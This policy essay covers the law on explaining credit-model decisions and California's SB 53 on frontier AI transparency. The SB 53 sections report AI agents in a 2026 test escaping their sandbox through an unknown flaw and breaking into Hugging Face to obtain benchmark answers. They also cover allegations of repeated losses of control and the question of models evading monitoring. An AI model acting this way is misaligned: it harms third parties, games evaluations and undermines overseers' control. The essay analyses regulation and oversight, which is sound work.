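Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is furthest behind on the share of credit limits in use (7 points) and length of credit history (5 points). Compared with all applicants, this applicant is furthest behind on credit use (8 points) and payment record (6 points). A lender that gives two reasons would therefore name a different second reason under each method, and both notices would be lawful.

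So even a simple model has no single correct list of reasons. But anyone with the table can check either list and also see that eight more points on any factor would have led to approval.

### Reasons from a complex model

In this scorecard, the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the values of others, so no table of points can show what each factor contributed. The lender then needs a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation.

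Suppose a model estimates that an applicant with no warning signs has a 4% risk of default. Several recent applications for credit add 8 percentage points. Heavy use of credit limits and a short credit history add 12 points, but only when they occur together. An applicant with all three signs has an estimated risk of 24%, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%.

One explanation method removes each sign in turn and records how far the risk falls. Another, from game theory, calculates Shapley values by adding the signs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the effect of each. Heavy use of credit limits adds 12 points if the short history has already been added and nothing if it hasn't, so its average is 6.

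| Warning sign | Fall in risk when only this sign is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of credit limits | 12 points | 6 points |
| Short credit history | 12 points | 6 points |
| Several recent applications | 8 points | 8 points |

The first method ranks the recent applications last and the second ranks them first. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Without the recent applications, the applicant's risk would still be 16% and the lender would still refuse. Removing either one of the other signs would bring the risk to 12%, and the lender would approve. The first method is more useful here for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

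A person can check this example by hand because three signs have only eight combinations, but a thousand signs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. Explanation methods for large models therefore generally rely on sampling or on assumptions about the model, and the lender has to check whether the resulting reasons are accurate.

### The consumer bureau's circulars

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that the law does not allow a lender to use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify and give accurate reasons for its decisions. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

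The following year, the CFPB addressed vague reasons in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). The CFPB's sample notice has a checklist of reasons, but a lender must not tick the closest item if the true reason isn't listed. For example, if a lender's model rejects applicants because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

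The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal notice, quoted by America's Credit Unions in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the decision "not necessarily final" but says the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents. A trade column by Liput (2026), *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a similar "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page shows no such circular, though it may not list circulars at all. The number could also be a mistake for 2022-03.

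Lenders must still give reasons. The circulars only interpreted the law, and the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, still required specific and accurate reasons in August 2026, after a revised Regulation B had taken effect. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the revision removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. State attorneys general and banking regulators can still enforce the duty to give reasons, but a lender with an opaque model probably has less to fear from the CFPB than it did in 2024.

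### The FICO challenge

Lenders would have little reason to use opaque models if simpler ones predicted equally well. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American consumer credit score, ran a public competition that gives some evidence on this. It gave entrants real applications from homeowners for credit lines secured on their homes, and asked them to predict who would repay, explain individual predictions, and explain the model as a whole.

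The data included the number of recent credit inquiries, the share of credit limits in use and the age of the oldest account. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) describes the target as repayment within two years.

IBM entered a model of only two rules, each with three conditions, which a loan officer could apply without a computer. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, and it won first place. To judge the entries, FICO showed the explanations, without the predictions, to data scientists who knew the field and asked them to work out what each model would predict. That test favours short rules, and it is a better measure of whether people can follow a model than of whether the model would make a lender money.

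*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), by a team that included Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, instead presents a "two-layer additive risk model", which combines related facts into subscores and the subscores into an estimate of risk. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that in a later test the model had an accuracy of 73.8%, give or take 2 points, the best of the models compared. Its AUC was 0.806, meaning it would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer about 81% of the time. A simpler version with one layer was almost as accurate, at 73.6%.

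The competition suited interpretable models because each of the 23 features had a plain meaning and, according to the Duke team, most algorithms perform almost equally well on data like this. One feature was an external estimate of the applicant's risk. A model can use it in a very simple rule, but a refused applicant learns hardly anything from hearing that an outside estimate was too low.

### Whether accuracy requires complexity

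In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argued that people often assume a more complex model must be more accurate, without building a good interpretable model to compare it with. When the data consist of meaningful features, the difference in accuracy is often negligible. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

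Rudin also objected to post-hoc explanations in principle. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be a model that people could understand, and the lender could use it instead. If the explanation matches the model on only 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the rest, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group they are in. She suggested that for some important decisions the law might forbid an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder rule would require the company to report how well interpretable models had performed.

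Later research gives her some support. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven interpretable additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Supervisory Highlights* (CFPB, 2025) reports that the bureau's examiners built alternatives to some credit card lenders' models. For most of the models, they found an alternative that appeared to predict about as well while reducing racial disparities. The alternatives used the same machine-learning algorithms, so they were no easier to interpret, but they show that a lender can often change its model considerably without losing accuracy.

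A lender could reply that small differences in accuracy are worth money. If it handles 100,000 applications a year, raising accuracy from 72% to 74% means 2,000 more correct predictions. If each is worth an illustrative $300, the lender gains $600,000 a year, which could easily pay for staff to produce and check post-hoc explanations. This estimate is rough because FICO's data contained similar numbers of good and bad borrowers, whereas most lenders see far fewer defaults.

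A better reply is that the FICO challenge fixed the inputs in advance. Lenders can buy many more kinds of data, and a complex model may find patterns in a thousand variables that don't appear in 23 well-chosen ones. An additive model with a thousand terms would also be hard to read. But Rudin's complaint was fair for at least some lenders, which hadn't checked that the extra data helped. CFPB examiners found car lenders that kept any variable that supposedly improved accuracy, without assessing how much it did.

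### Why these results do not apply to language models

The evidence for simple models comes from tables in which each column has a fixed meaning, such as the number of missed payments. A language model receives text, in which a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a designer cannot give "bank" a set number of points. The model also has to produce an open-ended answer instead of one estimate of risk. No one has built a scorecard that can draft a contract or repair a program, so there is no equally capable interpretable model that a rule could require developers to use.

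A language model's explanations are also harder to check than a credit model's. A lender can change one entry in an applicant's record and run the credit model again to see whether the result changes. Changing one word in a long document may make the text ungrammatical or alter the meaning of a whole paragraph, and the language model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the word. Reading the model's written reasoning can't replace this kind of test, because the reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

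A lender could still use a language model without letting it make the decision. The model might extract the applicant's income and number of overdrafts from bank statements, and an ordinary scorecard could then add up the points. The reasons for a refusal would come from the scorecard. The lender would have to check the extracted figures, which it could do against the statements.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

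The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after the credit agency.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed a credit agency's automated check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law by failing to explain the logic of the check or give adequate grounds for not doing so. But when the customer tried to enforce that ruling, a second court was unsure what the agency had to tell her, according to the CJEU's press release.

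The CJEU held that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she could understand, so sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the earlier example, the lender would tell the applicant that a longer credit history would have lowered the estimated risk from 24% to 12%. A company can explain a result this way without revealing its algorithm.

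Companies often argue that an explanation would expose trade secrets. Under the Court's ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's, as Stibbe explains in *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that an Austrian provision on trade secrets conflicted with EU law. The ruling therefore lets an official examine the algorithm in confidence while the customer receives only the explanation, though companies tend to treat these two disclosures as one.

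The weakness of this right is that someone has to pursue it. The Vienna court referred its questions in February 2022 and waited three years for the answer, and few people would go to court over a €10 phone contract. American lenders must notify every refused applicant, so that duty affects many more decisions, though each applicant learns less.

### Effects on the models lenders build

The CFPB's inspections are the best evidence of how lenders have responded to the duty to give reasons. Examiners found car lenders that used machine-learning models, some with more than 1,000 variables, and had not checked whether their methods of choosing reasons gave accurate results. The examiners told the lenders to test those methods, and the lenders changed their procedures and reported on the tests. The CFPB does not mention any lender that replaced its model with a simpler one.

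These lenders had adopted complex models even though the duty to give reasons was almost 50 years old, and the inspections led them to change their paperwork and testing more than their models. But the CFPB's report does not show how common such models are, because it covers only selected inspections, does not name the companies, and uses the plural even when a finding concerns one company.

Many lenders also fail at the simpler parts of the duty. *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that Federal Reserve examiners said in July 2025 that they often saw violations, including reasons that were not specific enough. If lenders can give generic reasons and seldom face a penalty, they have little incentive to choose a model that produces better ones.

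The duty to give reasons may also have encouraged the use of monotonicity constraints, which prevent a model from, say, treating an extra missed payment as a good sign. FICO required entries to its competition to satisfy them. A lender would struggle to defend a refusal that resulted from such a quirk, so the law gives companies a reason to want these constraints. But they also protect a model against accidental patterns in the data, and a lender might adopt them for that reason alone. The Duke team doubted whether FICO would want to release a fully interpretable model, since an opaque one could serve as its "secret sauce".

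*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors. This could put more pressure on model design than a notice with four reasons does, because a bank that uses 1,000 variables will have to show customers far more data, and handle more disputes about it, than a bank that uses 20.

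Present evidence suggests that the American duty to give reasons has made lenders produce them, and sometimes test them, but little of it shows that the duty has made lenders choose interpretable models. Researchers cannot observe which models the same lenders would have built without the duty. They could get closer to an answer by comparing lenders' credit models with their advertising models, where lenders do not have to explain a refusal. They could also check whether lenders adopted complex models faster after the CFPB withdrew its circulars in 2025.

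## California's SB 53 and the safety reports that came before it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish rules for preventing catastrophic harm and to follow them. Unlike credit law, which specifies what a lender must explain to a refused applicant, SB 53 leaves most of the content of these rules to the developer. It turned several voluntary promises, which AI companies had kept unevenly, into legal duties.

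### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and publicly reporting their models' capabilities and limitations.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

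All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The companies did much worse on promises that attract few customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk listed in the commitment, and the average score for protecting model weights was 17%.

These scores are rough. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep one of the others without disclosing it and score zero for it. Eight of the companies also received all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though they made no audio or image models. This added 13 percentage points to each one's score.

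The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, compared with 89% in the 2025 transparency index. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to vague wording in the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta earned that point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

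A second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty AI companies signed them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the American think tank CSIS. The commitments centred on safety frameworks, documents in which companies set out how they will recognise severe risks and what they will do about them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, graded the signatories on how well they had kept the commitments, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. A company that broke either set of promises faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

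### Late and missing system cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Before the card came out, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public.

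The White House commitments allowed for explanations like these. The 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, or than the company's own best model, and each company decided whether its own release qualified. All three companies had benchmark results ready on launch day. When a card is published several weeks later, many buyers have to compare the new model with its rivals without it.

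### Who SB 53 covers

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for the report on frontier AI policy that became the basis of SB 53. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Legislators also narrowed SB 53 as they considered it, which *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to lobbying by the technology industry. CSIS notes that in July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, then removed it.

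The Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties fall on large frontier developers, and the civil penalties apply only to them.

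The threshold is high, at about 177 times the computation IBM reported for its Granite model. Using outside estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above it: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

Those estimates may be wrong, because developers of leading models rarely disclose how much computation they used. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether the law applies to a particular model. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computation may also no longer be covered. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could check who is covered.

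### What a developer must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

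SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

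The Act also requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day they deploy it. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may put all this in a system card, so a company that already publishes good cards has little to add.

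A developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must tell readers what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, it would have affected the three late or missing cards differently. Grok 4 was probably above the computing threshold, so xAI would have owed a report at launch. OpenAI could still have released GPT-4.1 without one if the model was below the threshold, but this would have depended on the amount of computing used, not on the company's opinion of what counts as frontier. Google's position is harder to judge because the Act doesn't treat a release as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company could try to describe an experimental version that way. The argument would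 be weak for a model that anyone could use for ordinary work.

SB 53 does little about the other gaps in what developers disclose. A developer can comply without revealing its train-test overlap, how many model versions it tried on a leaderboard, or what data it trained on. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

### What a developer must tell the state

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.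 Developers' summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

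SB 53's whistleblower protection matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework. An employee who knows that staff skipped a promised test can reveal the breach. However, an engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Rules that a company writes for itself

SB 53's main innovation is to make a company's own framework binding. The developer, rather than the state, sets the level of risk at which it must hold back a model. If a large developer fails to comply with its framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a materially false statement, though the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

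This approach has practical advantages because developers know more than legislators about how to test their models and can revise a framework faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A binding promise is also more believable than a voluntary one. It works somewhat like the warranties that Grossman studied, because a careful developer takes less risk than a careless developer in making a precise promise.

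But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise to run a certain test on every new model. It expects the promise to bring in $200,000 worth of goodwill, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will skip the test in the rush before a launch. If the state imposed the full $1 million penalty for half of all breaches, the promise would cost the developer $150,000 on average, so it would be worth making. If the state penalised every breach, the average cost would be $300,000, and the developer would do better to write that it tests models "as appropriate".

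Strict enforcement could therefore make frameworks vaguer. A more careful developer, with a 5% chance of skipping the test, would still make the promise under strict enforcement, because it would expect to lose only $50,000. Buyers could then learn something from comparing frameworks, but only if they read them and treated vagueness as a bad sign. The laboratory evidence on how people respond when information is withheld suggests that many buyers would judge vague companies too generously.

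The Act limits vagueness somewhat by listing the ten subjects that a framework must cover. But it sets no minimum standard for most of them, and a company can weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a reason. The Midas Project objects to this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, arguing that the companies now write the standards by which others judge them.

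### The first disputes

An early dispute arose from unclear wording. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions.

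OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but a company that writes its own rule can defend itself more easily if the rule is unclear. SB 53 doesn't specify whether unclear wording should be read in the company's favour.

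In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the purposes of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It has a section on risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In its announcement, OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. A company with two frameworks could put modest promises in the one that regulators enforce and more ambitious ones in the other. But OpenAI's new framework was broader in at least one respect, because according to the Midas Project the older one has no assessment of loss of control.

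### The Hugging Face incident as a test of incident reporting

An incident in July 2026 seriously tested the reporting rules. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity for the test. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the benchmark they were taking.

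Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the Attorney General later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights or the deaths or losses in the definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury but has several conditions, which Arnold and Llerena applied to what the public knew in July.

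| Condition for a reportable incident without injury | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unclear, because the agents bypassed restrictions but may not have tried to hide it |
| This happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour | Arguably yes, because the test was for hacking inside a sandbox |
| It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited |

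The duty applies only when a developer meets every condition. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is backwards, since officials often need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. The duty also leaves the first judgement to the company, which has an interest in concluding that an incident doesn't qualify.

If OpenAI did have to report, officials would have learned little from the required form. OpenAI would have had to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, but not how the agents escaped, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings. The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary statement than it would have from a report under SB 53, which would have been confidential.

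The quarterly summaries of internal risks may not fill this gap, even though the models were in internal use. Developers only have to summarise assessments they have carried out, and the Act sets few requirements for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can encourage companies to skip assessments or make them less rigorous.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in August and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

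Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

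OpenAI had its own reasons to support this. It had already disclosed its worst known incident and was paying for more monitoring, so a general rule would place similar burdens on its rivals. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests the problem was common. A general rule also reduces the penalty for disclosing incidents before competitors do.

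The proposed definition is narrow, though. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that broke into only its own developer's systems. The Attorney General later alleged that OpenAI's agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed in its May framework to assess each new model in the four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The system cards for the three releases gave no tiers and had no sections for the categories.

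OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it described the May framework as explaining how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This suggests that OpenAI sees the May framework mainly as a description of what it does elsewhere. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it.

OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. But large developers must also publish a summary of the results of any catastrophic risk assessment they carry out under their framework, and a summary without the tier would seem incomplete. If OpenAI did not assign tiers, it may not have followed its own rules. No court has decided either point. If a court found a violation and counted each release once, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

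This dispute differs from the one in February because the alleged promise is precise. Anyone can open a system card and see whether it contains four tiers. OpenAI's card for Astra was frank about other things, such as the model's reduced monitorability. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider loss of control where relevant", the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. OpenAI is therefore in more legal difficulty because it made a clear promise, and other developers could learn from this to avoid making one.

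A watchdog can publicise a suspected breach, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53. So even a breach that outsiders can easily document may go unpunished if the state has other priorities.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

In November, two lawsuits filed in San Francisco Superior Court challenged the companies' conduct. The captions of both complaints list claims under laws that are older and more general than SB 53.

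Four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies know they cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm the models cause. The plaintiffs want a court order to restrain the companies.

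On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI alone. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that it did not follow its internal policies.

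According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. If that is accurate, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures covered about a third of the cases. The remaining incidents may have been less serious, and the two figures may use different definitions. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents, so outsiders cannot yet check either possibility.

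OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

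Pusateri's complaint raises a real question about incentives, because other companies will learn to say less if the one that discloses most is sued first. But Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI's public statements were misleading and incomplete. Hugging Face was also the first to announce the break-in. A court could discourage misleading disclosure without penalising OpenAI for the incidents it reported fully.

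The remedies may help explain why Bonta turned to the older laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below the $1 million maximum in SB 53. Eighty violations by each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued would come to only $400,000, though the total could be much larger if a court counted each person misled. He is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. An unfair competition claim can also cover an incident that SB 53's reporting rules may miss.

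These general laws are less predictable than a specific duty. A developer can read SB 53 to find out what to publish, but it is much harder to predict what a court will consider an unfair way to test an AI model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Both laws resemble California's, but CSIS identifies a few important differences.

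| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |

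Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so if the Hugging Face incident wasn't reportable under SB 53, New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference. Illinois goes further by requiring outside evaluation. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's records could check whether the developer had assigned the risk tiers it promised, instead of having to infer this from a system card.

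### Too weak or too burdensome

The industry's strongest objection to SB 53 concerns the number of laws rather than the work each one requires. The Act's preamble says that the major developers already routinely published frameworks, and they can put the required reports in their existing system cards. But a company may have to satisfy three states with different deadlines, and more states are considering bills. The Trump administration opposes such laws in general. In December 2025 it created a task force to challenge them in court, and it has threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI rules it considers onerous.

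*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since proposed that Congress put the three state laws into federal law. A single national standard would reduce the cost of complying, and a company that already complies in California has little to lose from one.

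Critics who find the law too weak have better evidence. The events of 2026 showed that the law's definition of incidents may exclude a cyberattack by hundreds of agents, and that one developer seems to treat its own framework as an explanatory document.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step. They argue that officials know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, and that SB 53 will produce the evidence they need to write better ones. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and public bodies then verify what the companies say. Several contributors have an interest in the outcome. Singer helped write the report SB 53 is based on, and others have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

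The report identifies open questions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

So far, California has trusted developers' reports more than it has verified them. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand its test records. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from the Attorney General's investigation, in which he used subpoenas, not from the routine reports the Act requires. From January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The Act requires the figures to be anonymous and combined, so buyers may learn how many incidents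 there were but not which developers' models caused them.

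## Training-data disclosure in the European Union and California

Unlike SB 53, two other laws require AI developers to disclose what data they used to train their models. The European Union's AI Act has required a public summary of training data for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has required one for generative AI since January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted statements under AB 2013, but an author or artist could not use them to find out whether a model was trained on a particular work. When researchers looked for the European summaries in January 2026, they found none from those three companies, or from Meta, Mistral or xAI.

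### Why developers guard their training data

Lawsuits are the most immediate reason for secrecy. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that copyright litigation has given developers an incentive to stay vague. The risk of naming sources depends on law that courts are still working out. If American courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, which requires no permission, disclosure will be less risky for developers. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that it would then do little to protect creators.

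Developers also keep their training data secret to protect it from rivals. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders know little about the data that made DeepSeek's R1 model so good at mathematics and coding. Developers train on as much of the public web as they can, so much of their raw material is the same, and the secrets worth keeping are how they select data and which private sources they use.

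Developers obtain some of those private sources through licensing deals. They have begun to buy exclusive access to data, and a contract can forbid them to discuss the deal, as IBM said of one of its four suppliers. If a developer names the publishers it pays, other publishers may ask for the same terms. Shen and colleagues observe that exclusive deals now sometimes cover test questions, citing OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A buyer comparing scores on that benchmark would want to know about such a deal.

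### Article 53 of the AI Act

Article 53 gives the developer of a general-purpose model four duties, which Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, summarise. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation of the model for regulators, chiefly the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- give usage information to companies that build on the model;
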